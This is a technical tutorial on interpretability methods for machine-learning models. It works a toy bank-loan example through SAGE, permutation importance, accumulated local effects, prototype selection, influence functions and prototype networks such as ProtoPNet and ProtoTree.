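Testing each feature alone can miss what features predict together. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of an outcome that is the product of two independent features, each averaging zero, plus noise. Neither feature predicts the outcome alone, but together they predict everything except the noise. Removing one feature at a time fails when two features are duplicates, because the remaining one still provides the same information.

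*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which deals with both by applying Shapley's averaging over orders to the model's error. SAGE starts by giving everyone the average prediction, then reveals the features one by one and credits each with the drop in error it produces. For the loan model, we treat the formula's own scores as the correct outcomes. Predicting 45 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 540.7. Revealing income alone cuts this to 133.3, revealing debt alone cuts it to 204.7, and revealing both cuts it to zero. Income therefore removes 407.3 if it comes first and 204.7 if it comes second, an average of 306. Debt averages 234.7, and years at address gets zero. The values add up to 540.7, so income accounts for 57% of the reduction in error.

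SAGE and mean absolute SHAP values can differ greatly for a harmful feature. Suppose somebody altered a perfect scoring formula so that it added or subtracted 5 points for each applicant based on a fair coin flip. The coin flip's mean absolute SHAP value would be 5, because it always moves the score by 5 points. Its permutation importance would be zero, because reshuffling the coin flips leaves the mean squared error at 25. Its SAGE value would be −25, because the error would fall to zero without it.

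Like exact Shapley values for one case, exact SAGE values are impractical to compute when there are many features. Covert and colleagues therefore estimate them by sampling random orders of the features, and stop when the uncertainty is small, for instance when the largest standard deviation is 1% of the range of the estimated values. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package that includes SAGE, does not treat the resulting confidence intervals as proper statistical inference, because it is unclear how often they contain the true value.

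SAGE scores also depend on how unknown features are filled in. SAGE's definition uses the conditional version, but *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) notes that exact conditional sampling is intractable, so software usually permutes values independently, as in the calculation above. With conditional filling from the six records, income and years at address would get 181.6 each and debt 177.4. Two perfectly correlated features always tie with conditional filling, as they did in Q's conditional attributions. The tie supports Sarpong and Commey's warning against using global Shapley scores automatically to select features, because years at address gets a third of the credit even though the bank could delete it without losing any accuracy.

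### When two features carry the same information

Suppose the bank adopts a second formula that splits income's weight equally between income and years at address: 40 + 2.5 × income + 2.5 × years at address − 4 × debt, with the same deduction as before. Each customer has the same value for income and years at address, so all six scores stay the same, but permutation importance changes a lot.

| Decisions flipped, of 36 | First formula | Second formula |
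|---|---|---|
| Income alone | 13 | 2 |
| Years at address alone | 0 | 2 |
| Debt alone | 5 | 5 |
| Income and years together | 13 | 13 |

Debt now seems to matter most. When income changes alone, years at address keeps the score near its old value, and income does the same when years at address changes alone. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error, permutation importance is proportional to the square of a feature's weight, so a feature with half the weight gets a quarter of the importance. The importances of income and years at address therefore add up to only half of what a single feature with their combined weight would get. The other half appears only when both features change together.

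Correlation between features can also raise their measured importance. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features with known weights and gave two of the features a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, those two ranked above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight, while linear models kept the correct order. This happened because shuffling creates the same kind of unrealistic hybrids as the independent Shapley calculation, which forces models to extrapolate, and flexible models do so unreliably. In their example, a model that includes sex and pregnancy would have to make predictions for pregnant men.

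Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found an extreme case in the Boston housing data, using a linear regression with interaction terms. Ordinary shuffling gave a zoning variable an importance of about 220, the highest of any variable. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations, its importance fell to 0.72. SHAP values were also distorted. For a house with a predicted value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, the property tax rate received an attribution of 448, because the calculation included implausible versions of the house, one with a predicted value of −1,000. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

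### What the remedies cost

Grouping is the simplest remedy. Shuffling income and years as a pair restores the 13 flips and needs no new model. However, someone must decide which features belong together, and checking every pair among thirty features takes 435 tests. The group's score also doesn't show how much the model relies on each feature in it. Some unrealistic cases remain too, because a customer with an income of 8 can still receive a debt of 7.

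Conditional permutation swaps a feature's values only between cases that are alike in the other features. In the bank's records, customers with the same number of years at the address also have the same income, so swapping their incomes changes nothing, and income scores zero under both formulas. Hooker and Mentch call this loss of importance the compensation effect. Removing a feature and retraining the model has the same result, since the new model could use years at address instead. Retraining also requires training one new model per feature, and Fisher and colleagues object that it compares two models rather than measuring how much either relies on the feature. Conditional permutation keeps the original model but needs a second model of how each feature depends on the rest. The restricted shuffle of Borgonovo and colleagues is guaranteed to produce realistic data only if the dependence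 between features has a particular mathematical form, a Gaussian copula.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed as a replacement for partial dependence, avoid large unrealistic changes by making small ones:

1. Divide the range of income into intervals with about the same number of customers in each.
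2. For every customer in an interval, score that customer at the interval's upper and lower ends, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

With interval ends at 2, 3, 6 and 8, the first formula gives income steps of 5, 15 and 10, or 5 points per unit, and gives years at address a flat line. The second formula gives each feature 2.5 points per unit, which is its true weight. The method scores each case twice, whereas partial dependence scores each case once for every point on the curve, so a 50-point partial dependence curve takes 25 times as many evaluations.

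The method's weakness is that its results depend on the grid. The three intervals above miss the 12-point deduction because both customers with high debts have incomes between 2 and 3, and the deduction applies at both ends of that interval. With two intervals that meet at 4, the average change from 2 to 4 is 18 points instead of 10. Real datasets allow finer grids (*BRP-GABLE* (2026), a prediction framework, uses 20 intervals), but interactions remain a problem. Apley warns that when features interact strongly, their curves may not mean much on their own.

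Researchers disagree about whether the compensation effect is a fault. Hooker and Mentch think lower scores for correlated features are to be expected. Zhu and Apley consider them as worrying as extrapolation, because in a linear model a correlation of 0.9 between two features cuts each one's conditional importance to 19% of its uncorrelated value, so a minor third feature could rank above both. They propose a score based on how much ALE-style curves vary, and in their tests it ranked features more reliably than the older measures when correlations were strong. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two other scores based on ALE. One was far from their ground truth, and the other gave correlated features the same importance as uncorrelated features of equal weight. Equal importance is correct if importance means how strongly the model responds to a feature, but not if it means the information that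 only that feature supplies.

The choice of measure therefore depends on the decision being made, as Yasenov and Adams-Cohen argue. A bank deciding whether to stop collecting years at address needs a conditional measure, which correctly assigns that feature zero importance. If the bank wants a cheap substitute for income, it should test how well each feature predicts alone, and years at address would work perfectly. But if it expects applicants who earn a lot and have just moved, the correlation between income and years at address will no longer hold, so it needs to know how the formula responds to each feature separately.

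The bank cannot use any of these measures to find out which features every accurate model must use. A third formula could replace income with years at address everywhere, including in the deduction, and still give all six customers the same scores. Income would then flip no decisions and years at address would flip 13. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict about equally well. If even the highest value is low, the feature is dispensable, and if even the lowest is high, every good model of that type needs it. They used this range to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending and that outsiders cannot inspect. They concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their accurate substitute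 models relied on those features as much as COMPAS did.

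## Selecting representative examples and comparing a case with them

A few well-chosen customers can show an auditor what kinds of people the bank approves and refuses, which a ranking of the bank's columns by feature importance can't. The methods in this section choose these customers for an already trained model, whereas some networks learn prototypes during training. The selection depends on how we measure similarity, the rule we use to pick examples, and how many we keep.

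### Measuring similarity

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance between raw inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. Q and customer 4 differ only by one unit of debt, so their distance is 1.

Raw distance doesn't reflect how the model uses its inputs. Consider an applicant with Q's income of 3 and debt of 7 who has lived at the same address for nine years. The score is still 15. But measured on all three columns, this applicant is nearer to customer 2, whom the bank approved (6.00), than to customer 4, whom it refused (6.08). We can avoid the problem by using only income and debt from here on, but an auditor of a real model may not know which columns to leave out. As the number of columns grows, the raw distances between cases also become almost equal, which is why Karolczak and Stefanowski call similarity in wide tables unstable.

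Another option is to use the model itself to measure distance. A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, and if two inputs have similar lists just before the output, the network treats them as similar when making its prediction. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest measuring the distance between these lists. The lists have to come from the network being explained, since another network may separate cases that this one treats as the same.

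For a random forest, Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, use a measure that Breiman and Cutler devised. Each tree sends a case through a series of questions to an end point called a leaf, and two cases are close if they often reach the same leaf:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (trees in which a and b share a leaf) / (all trees)

A forest might have four trees that each test one condition: income below 4, income below 5, debt above 3.5, or debt above 5. Q and customer 4 get the same result on all four tests, so their distance is 0. Customer 6 matches Q on two tests, for a distance of 0.5, and customer 2 matches on none, for a distance of 1. Years at address doesn't affect the distance because no tree tests it. In gradient-boosted trees, which build up a prediction by successive corrections, some trees affect the result much more than others. Tan and colleagues therefore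 weight each tree by the squared size of its correction step times the variance of its predictions.

### The most central customer in each group

A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the others. Unlike an average, it is always a real case. The k-medoids problem is to choose a set M of k cases that makes this sum over all cases s as small as possible:

f(M) = Σ distance from s to the nearest member of M

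To describe a classifier, we count only prototypes in the same class as s, meaning those for which the model makes the same decision. With one prototype per decision, we can check the six customers by hand.

| | Decision | Total distance to the others in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | approve | 3.41 |
| Customer 2 | approve | 2.83 |
| Customer 3 | approve | 3.41 |
| Customer 4 | refuse | 3.65 |
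| Customer 5 | refuse | 5.02 |
| Customer 6 | refuse | 5.84 |

Customers 2 and 4 are the medoids. Customer 6 is the worst covered, at a distance of 2.24 from customer 4, while the other three are each 1.41 from their medoid.

This result depends on the units used for debt. If the bank recorded debt in units half as large, every debt figure would double. Halving the formula's debt coefficient and adjusting the threshold for the deduction could keep the scores the same. But customer 2 would no longer be the medoid, because customers 1 and 3 would each have a total distance of 4.24 to the other customers, compared with 4.47 for customer 2. Leaf distance doesn't have this weakness, since a tree trained on the doubled figures can have debt thresholds twice as large.

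### Two customers as a description of the bank

Prototypes become a global description of the model if we use them to make predictions, giving each applicant the decision of the nearest prototype. The surrogate fidelity of this rule is the share of cases in which it agrees with the model. With customers 2 and 4 as prototypes, the rule reproduces all six decisions, so its fidelity is 100%.

Applicant R has an income of 5 and a debt of 4. R scores 49, one point short, so the bank refuses the application. R is closer to customer 2 (distance 2.24) than to customer 4 (distance 2.83), so the prototype rule classifies R as approved.

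R is not an isolated case. If we test every whole-number combination of income from 2 to 8 and debt from 2 to 7, the rule agrees with the bank on 39 of 42 applicants, or 93%. It approves the other three, whom the bank refuses. Customer 2 stands for 21 of the 42, of whom the bank refuses 3, and customer 4 stands for the other 21, all of whom the bank refuses. Tan and colleagues report the same two figures for each of their prototypes, the share of cases assigned to it and the share of those cases with the right label. These are more informative than one overall percentage because they show which prototype's cases contain the errors.

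The errors arise because the prototype rule and the bank place the border between the groups differently. The rule approves where 8 × income − 6 × debt exceeds 13, so its border is the line halfway between customers 2 and 4. The bank approves where 5 × income − 4 × debt is at least 10. The two borders are almost parallel, but at a debt of 4 the rule approves incomes above about 4.6, while the bank requires at least 5.2. The prototypes represent the middle of each group, and the border between them depends on the distance measure, so it need not match the bank's.

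Even if the prototype rule reproduced every decision, it would not reveal the 12-point deduction. Anyone with an income below 4 and a debt above 5 scores under 40 before the deduction, so the deduction never changes a decision. It affects only scores, which the prototype rule doesn't reproduce.

Adding customer 6 as a third prototype corrects R and one other applicant, but the rule again makes three mistakes on the 42. Customer 6 is now the nearest prototype to some applicants whom the bank approves, such as one with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, who scores 53. Two further applicants are exactly as far from customer 2 as from customer 6. Tan and colleagues similarly found on real data that accuracy rose and fell as they added prototypes, so they tuned the number separately for each dataset and method.

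### MMD-critic and the cases that prototypes miss

Medoids minimise the distance to each case, but they may give a poor idea of how common each kind of case is. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, introduced MMD-critic, which picks prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the data and then picks criticisms, cases that the prototypes represent badly. Its measure of similarity is a kernel, usually k(a, b) = exp(−γ × distance²). This is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if γ is large. For n cases x and m prototypes z, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is:

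MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many cases, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

Checking every possible set would take too long on a large dataset, so the method is greedy and repeatedly adds whichever case lowers MMD² most. With γ = 0.1, it picks customer 2 first, which leaves MMD² at 0.42. Customer 3 is the next most similar to the customers as a whole, but adding it would lower MMD² only to 0.34 because it duplicates customer 2. Adding customer 4 instead lowers MMD² to 0.04, so the method chooses the same two customers as k-medoids. It doesn't use the bank's decisions, so its prototypes describe the data rather than the model. To learn about the model, an analyst must also run it on the selected cases or make a separate selection within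 each predicted class.

To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, the difference between a case's average similarity to the data and its average similarity to the prototypes:

w(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

The method chooses cases for which w is far from zero in either direction, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another. With γ = 1, the first criticism is customer 6, where w is 0.16, against about 0.12 for each of the other three candidates. This agrees with the distances. With γ = 0.1, the first criticism is customer 5, at −0.06, and customer 6 is close to zero. A negative value means that the prototypes overstate the number of customers in that region, so a reader who takes "criticism" to mean a case the prototypes fail to represent would misunderstand customer 5. The bank's records don't determine which γ is right.

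The theory behind the greedy search also offers limited assurance. Greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value for objectives with diminishing returns, and MMD-critic's objective qualifies under certain conditions on the kernel. Jitkrittum (2017) sets out these conditions in a talk on the method, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, and asks what happens when n, the number of cases, is very large. One condition limits the similarity between any two different cases to 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3). For six customers the limit is 0.004, whereas customers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.14 even at γ = 1. For a thousand customers it is about a billionth, so practically no two customers could resemble each other. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the search may well do better than the theory guarantees.

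Kim and colleagues used the method's prototypes to classify handwritten digits, and it did about as well as k-medoids or better. It was particularly good at choosing the first few prototypes. They also applied the method to photographs of dog breeds, which they compared using an image network's internal numbers. The criticisms included dogs in costumes, dogs in motion and a black-and-white picture. In a pilot study, people sorted new animal pictures into groups and got 87.5% right with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and 55% with randomly chosen pictures. The study had only four participants, too few to show that the criticisms helped.

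### Prototypes for tree ensembles

SM-A, the main method of Tan and colleagues, applies greedy k-medoids to leaf distance. It starts with an imaginary prototype in each class, at the maximum distance from every case. At each step, it adds the real case from any class that most reduces the total distance, so a class with several kinds of members can get more prototypes than a uniform one. The 63% guarantee applies to the reduction in total distance from the starting point. The user chooses the number of prototypes.

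*A-PETE* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2024) automates that last choice. It stops when the newest prototype's gain differs from the previous one's by less than a set fraction, 5% by default. We can try both methods on the bank's customers, using Euclidean distance and placing the imaginary prototypes at a distance of 4. The first three picks are customers 2, 4 and 6, and the first five gains are 9.17, 8.35, 2.24, 1.41 and 1.41. The last two gains are equal, so A-PETE stops at the fifth pick and keeps five of the six customers as representatives. Six cases are a harsh test, but they show that the rule detects when gains level off, not when they become too small to be worth having. Karolczak and Stefanowski also tried a threshold of 1% on two of their six datasets, after the default gave poor results.

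Tan and colleagues compared leaf distance with Euclidean distance on six two-class datasets, using SM-A and a random forest. Leaf distance gave higher accuracy on five, including handwritten 4s and 9s (97% against 93%), but lower accuracy on pictures of guitars and mandolins (79% against 88%). SM-A used 163 prototypes for the digits, far more than a person would study. Karolczak and Stefanowski later limited SM-A to at most 20 prototypes and also got 97% on the digits, using 14.

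Prototypes can give accurate classifications without being typical of their class. Tan and colleagues also tried picking whichever example most improved the accuracy of the nearest-prototype rule. This method reached 97% accuracy with only 18 digits, but they lay along the border between the classes, with 4s and 9s alternating. The average case was 0.61 from its nearest prototype, compared with 0.23 under SM-A. Such examples show where the forest separates the classes, which customers 2 and 4 could not show the bank, but they are poor examples of a typical 4.

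These accuracies measure how often the prototypes predict the true labels, not surrogate fidelity, which is how often they agree with the forest. On diabetes data, SM-A's prototypes scored 77% and the forest 72%, so the prototypes must disagree with the forest on some cases and describe it wrongly there. The *A-PETE* results are also accuracies, although the paper refers to fidelity. The prototypes came close to the forest on five datasets, but on Compass, a set of criminal-justice records, they scored 32% and the forest 66%.

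*Alike Parts* reports fidelity figures, which measure how often the nearest prototype gave the same prediction as the forest on test cases. Karolczak and Stefanowski compared A-PETE and SM-A with a simpler rule that picks the same number of medoids in every class, and with three simple models trained to copy the forest: naive Bayes, logistic regression and a single decision tree.

| Agreement with the forest (%) | A-PETE | SM-A | Equal number per class | Best simple model |
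|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 78.7 | 78.7 | 93.2 | 83.3 |
| Rain in Australia | 93.0 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 93.2 |
| Breast cancer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.7 |
| Diabetes | 90.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 89.0 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 91.3 |
| Wine quality | 76.0 | 76.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |

The plainer rule matched or beat both adaptive methods on five of the six datasets. On the apples dataset, the adaptive methods copied the forest less accurately than any of the three simple models did.

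All the prototype figures are best cases, because Karolczak and Stefanowski chose the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test data. An earlier version of the work, *This part looks alike this* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025), reported accuracies of 42% to 78% for A-PETE and 34% to 71% for SM-A on the same six datasets. The switch from accuracy to fidelity can hardly explain the whole difference, and different tuning is the likelier cause. On breast cancer, A-PETE went from 49% accuracy to 100% fidelity. If only the measure had changed, the forest would have been wrong about half the time, yet the equal-number rule reached 94% accuracy on the same data.

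High fidelity is also partly due to the distance measure. Two cases that share a leaf in every tree get the same prediction, and finding the nearest prototype requires running the whole forest. A person with a printed list of prototypes has to judge similarity by eye, so the table doesn't show how well that person would predict the forest's output.

### Prototype, neighbour or influential record

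When a bank officer explains a decision by citing a past customer as "a similar case", the phrase can mean three things. The nearest prototype is the closest of the few cases chosen to represent a class. The nearest neighbour is the closest case in the whole file, whether or not it is typical. An influential record is one whose presence in the training data changed the prediction, and it need not resemble the applicant.

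The first two already differ for R. The nearest prototype is customer 2, who was approved, but the nearest neighbour is customer 6, who was refused and is only one unit of income away. For Q, customer 4 is the nearest prototype, but customer 5 is equally close and has the same debt. An officer who wants the best precedent should search the whole file, but one who wants to know whether Q is an ordinary refusal needs the prototype, since even a very odd applicant may have an equally odd neighbour.

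Influence is a question about training. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the underlying counterfactual: how would the prediction change if a particular training example were altered or removed? The direct test is to remove the example and train again, which is too expensive to repeat for every example in a large dataset. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining. For a training example z and an output f, the formula is:

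influence(z, f) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's fitted parameters and L(z, θ) for its error on z. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which z pushes the parameters. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training error curves around θ. Its inverse converts the push into a change in the parameters, which is larger where the error is flat, and ∇f converts that change into a change in the output. The result is the influence of z, the effect of giving it slightly more weight. *CUPID* (2025), a study of training data for robots, explains that removing one of n examples changes the output by about −1/n times its influence.

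The derivation assumes that f and L are smooth, that training has reached a minimum where the error curves upwards in every direction, and that the change in weight is small. Decision trees are not smooth, so Tan and colleagues left influence methods out of their comparison.

The bank's formula was not fitted to training data, so we need a model that was. Suppose an analyst uses least squares to fit a straight line that predicts the six customers' scores from income alone. The line is 45 + 10.4 × (income − 5), and it predicts 24.1 for Q. The table shows how that prediction changes when customers are removed.

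| Removed | Influence estimate | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 4 | +1.59 | +2.31 |
| Customer 5 | +1.41 | +2.76 |
| Customer 6 | −2.24 | −2.81 |
| Customers 4 and 5 together | +3.01 | +14.29 |

Each of the other three customers changes the prediction by less than 1. Customer 6 is the most influential record, even though customer 4 has exactly Q's income. The line underestimates customer 6 by 9.4 points, its largest error, and large errors strongly affect a least-squares fit. The best prototypes are probably often not the most influential records, because a record that fits the pattern badly tends to affect the model more than a typical one does.

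| | Applicant Q | Applicant R |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | customer 4 | customer 2 |
| Nearest neighbour | customers 4 and 5 | customer 6 |
| Most influential on the fitted line | customer 6 | customer 6 |

The estimates rank customer 6 first, as refitting does, but they are too small because removing one of six customers is not a small change. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes replacing each estimate with a Newton step, which accounts for the change in curvature when a record is removed. For a group, the steps are added together. For this line, the Newton step gives the exact effect of removing any one customer, but the steps for customers 4 and 5 add up to only 5.07, still far below 14.29. If only one of them is removed, the other's low score still holds the line down, whereas removing both leaves no low scores to do so.

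### Influence in large language models

Neural networks violate the assumption about curvature, because their training error also has flat and downward-curving directions. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions then approximate the proximal Bregman response function instead. This is roughly the change in the output if training continued from the finished model with z weighted differently and a penalty for moving far from that model. That is a narrower question than what a model trained from scratch without z would do.

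The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has a billion billion entries for a model with a billion internal numbers. Researchers therefore use approximations such as random projection, which compresses the gradients into much shorter lists. Software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) now packages these methods for large language models. Researchers have used influence functions to trace reasoning, factual recall and generalisation back to training text, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* does the same for grammar. It normalises the scores so that sentences with unusually large gradients don't dominate the list, which is the problem customer 6 posed on a small scale. A different approach follows an example's effect through successive training steps, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests it on models as they acquire new capabilities.

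The reliability of these results is less settled. *Under the Influence* (2026) evaluated several influence methods on small GPT-2 language models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers chose behaviours that plausibly depend on specific training examples, yet interactions between examples still played a considerable part. This matters because, as customers 4 and 5 show, scores for single records can badly understate their combined effect. The study used only one random seed, although influence scores are known to vary with the randomness of training, and it leaves open whether its findings hold for larger models. For now, a list of influential documents for a large model is best treated as a set of candidates to test by retraining a smaller model.

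### The cost of showing real records

All these explanations can reveal one person's data to another. If the bank justifies its refusals with customer 4, every refused applicant learns that somebody has an income of 3, a debt of 6 and three years at the address. A colleague or neighbour may recognise the customer. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski warn of two attacks. Linkage matches a record with other data to identify the person, and membership inference establishes that someone's record was in the training data. Anyone who recognises the person in a published prototype knows that their record was in the training data. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that the risk is severe under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, but they don't measure how often such an attack would succeed. Criticisms are probably riskier than prototypes, since unusual people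 are easier to recognise.

As a solution, they propose generating synthetic prototypes with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. The prototypes would then no longer be real cases from the training data, as they had required in *A-PETE*. A synthetic customer can have a combination of features that no real customer has, so the bank would have to check that the combination is plausible. The guarantee also limits how closely the synthetic customers can resemble a small group of real customers, which may be the group an auditor most needs to see.

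Even a record that the bank may lawfully show can have too many columns to read. People have to read a table row one value at a time, whereas they recognise a photograph at a glance. Karolczak and Stefanowski give the example of a row with 500 columns and compare it with the estimate that working memory holds about seven items. An applicant would have to compare two such rows, or more if the explanation includes a prototype from the other class. Highlighting the features that a case shares with its prototype shortens the task, but choosing which ones to highlight requires an attribution method, which involves further choices.

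## Training a classifier that decides by similarity to prototypes

A prototype network computes its class scores from the input's similarity to stored prototypes, so changing a prototype changes the scores. The bank's formula, by contrast, never compares Q with customer 4. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), which most later designs modify. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

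### From a photograph to class scores

ProtoPNet processes a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, produces a grid of 7 × 7 patches and turns each patch into a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. This list is the patch's embedding. Patches with similar content should get similar lists.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² between every prototype and every patch, and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.2, and the similarity approaches 0 as the distance grows.
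3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 patches, so a beak counts the same wherever it is in the picture.
4. For each class, the network multiplies the similarities by a set of weights and adds them up. The softmax function then turns the class scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with two prototypes each. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other class.

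| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 2.40 | +2.40 | −1.20 |
| A2 | 1.0 | 0.69 | +0.69 | −0.35 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.55 | +1.10 |
| B2 | 3.0 | 0.29 | −0.14 | +0.29 |
| Total | | | 2.40 | −0.16 |

Softmax gives class A a probability of 0.93. A's total happens to equal A1's similarity because A2 adds as much as B's prototypes subtract. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.5 to a prototypical head of that species and 4.4 to a prototypical wing.

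### Three stages of training

The first stage adjusts the embedding and the prototypes together while keeping the weights at 1 and −0.5. It minimises a sum of three terms over the n training photographs:

loss = CrsEnt + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

CrsEnt = −(1/n) Σ log(probability of photograph i's correct class)

Clst = (1/n) Σ (smallest d² from any patch of photograph i to a prototype of its own class)

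Sep = −(1/n) Σ (smallest d² from any patch of photograph i to a prototype of another class)

The cross-entropy term, CrsEnt, penalises wrong or low-confidence predictions. The clustering term, Clst, pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the correct class, and the separation term, Sep, pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes. If the photograph in the example belongs to class A, the three terms are 0.07, 0.1 and −0.5. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight Clst and Sep. Separation discourages prototypes of parts that many species share, such as a plain black wing, because patches from photographs of the other species would lie close to them.

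At this point a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real photograph. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the embedding of the closest patch from a training photograph of the same class, so that people can see it. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't change a correct prediction as long as the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class leads by enough. For m prototypes per class, the lead must be at least 2m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the movement. The logarithm is always greater than log 2, so ten prototypes per class require a lead of at least about 13.9, however little the prototypes move. Because this requirement is so strict, measuring accuracy again after projection is safer than relying on the theorem.

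The third stage keeps the embedding and prototypes fixed and refits the weights. A penalty pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning of the form "this is a B because it doesn't look like an A". If all these weights became zero, A would score 3.09 and B 1.39, and A's probability would fall from 0.93 to 0.85.

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on top of six ordinary image networks and compared each version with the original. Accuracy changed by anywhere from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.9. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, on par with some of the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes. These figures are for photographs cropped to the bird. On full photographs, three of the ProtoPNets scored 4 to 6 points lower, and *ProtoMask* (2025) reports that nearly every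 prototype model it tested also lost accuracy without cropping.

### One model, two kinds of explanation

The column for A's score in the table is a local explanation of one prediction. For each prototype, a user can see three things, as Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, describe: its relevance, which is its weight times its similarity; a map of where it matched the photograph; and the training photograph it came from. (Whether the highlighted region really produced the similarity needs a separate test.)

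The complete list of prototypes and weights is a global explanation. In the example, it consists of four patches and eight weights, which are enough to calculate any photograph's class scores from its similarities to the patches. But the list doesn't explain why the network's embedding gave two patches similar numbers, which is presumably why Bontempelli and colleagues call these models "gray-box" classifiers.

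For 200 species the list is much longer. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, so there are 2,000 patches and 400,000 weights to inspect. When *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) retrained ProtoPNet on the birds, 99.3% of the weights ended up near zero, but about 2,800 did not, and roughly a fifth of those were negative. An average photograph activated 1,348 prototypes, counting those with at least a tenth of the highest similarity, so a display of the five strongest omits nearly all of them.

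Many of the prototypes are also duplicates. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a class in which six of the ten prototypes match almost the same wing pattern. This happens partly because the loss function has no term that penalises similarity between prototypes of the same class. Its separation term only keeps prototypes away from photographs of other classes.

Other prototypes show the background, as Lin and Wright found for five of the American goldfinch's ten. Chen and colleagues observed that the patches closest to a background prototype usually come from several classes, and they used this to remove such prototypes automatically. In the 2025 retraining, the same procedure removed only about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, yet accuracy fell by a point, so the removed prototypes had evidently contributed to the predictions. A background prototype can reveal a spurious signal,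 such as sea behind a seabird, but only to someone who reads far enough down the list of prototypes to find it.

### Shorter lists

Rules can shorten the global explanation. Parise and Mac Namee (2025), in *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, trained a ProtoPNet on ten bird species, recorded each prototype as present or absent in 280 further photographs, and ran a rule-learning program on the results. One rule predicts a black-billed cuckoo if prototypes 77 and 78 are present and prototype 22 is absent. The program produced 71 rules with an average of 2.42 conditions, short enough to read in a few minutes. However, the rules match the network's decision on only 70% of photographs, a measure called surrogate fidelity. Reducing a similarity to "present" or "absent" also discards differences such as the one between 2.40 and 0.69, which was decisive in the worked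 example.

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which makes the rules part of the model. ProtoTree is a decision tree with one prototype at each branching point. If d is the distance (not squared) from the prototype to the closest patch, a share e^(−d) of the photograph's weight goes right, meaning "present", and the rest goes left. Prototype A1, with a squared distance of 0.1, would send 73% to the right, and B2, with a squared distance of 3.0, would send 82% to the left. A path that requires A1 to be present and B2 to be absent would receive 0.73 × 0.82, or 60%. Each end point of the tree holds a set of class probabilities, and the prediction is the average of these sets, weighted by the share that reaches each end point.

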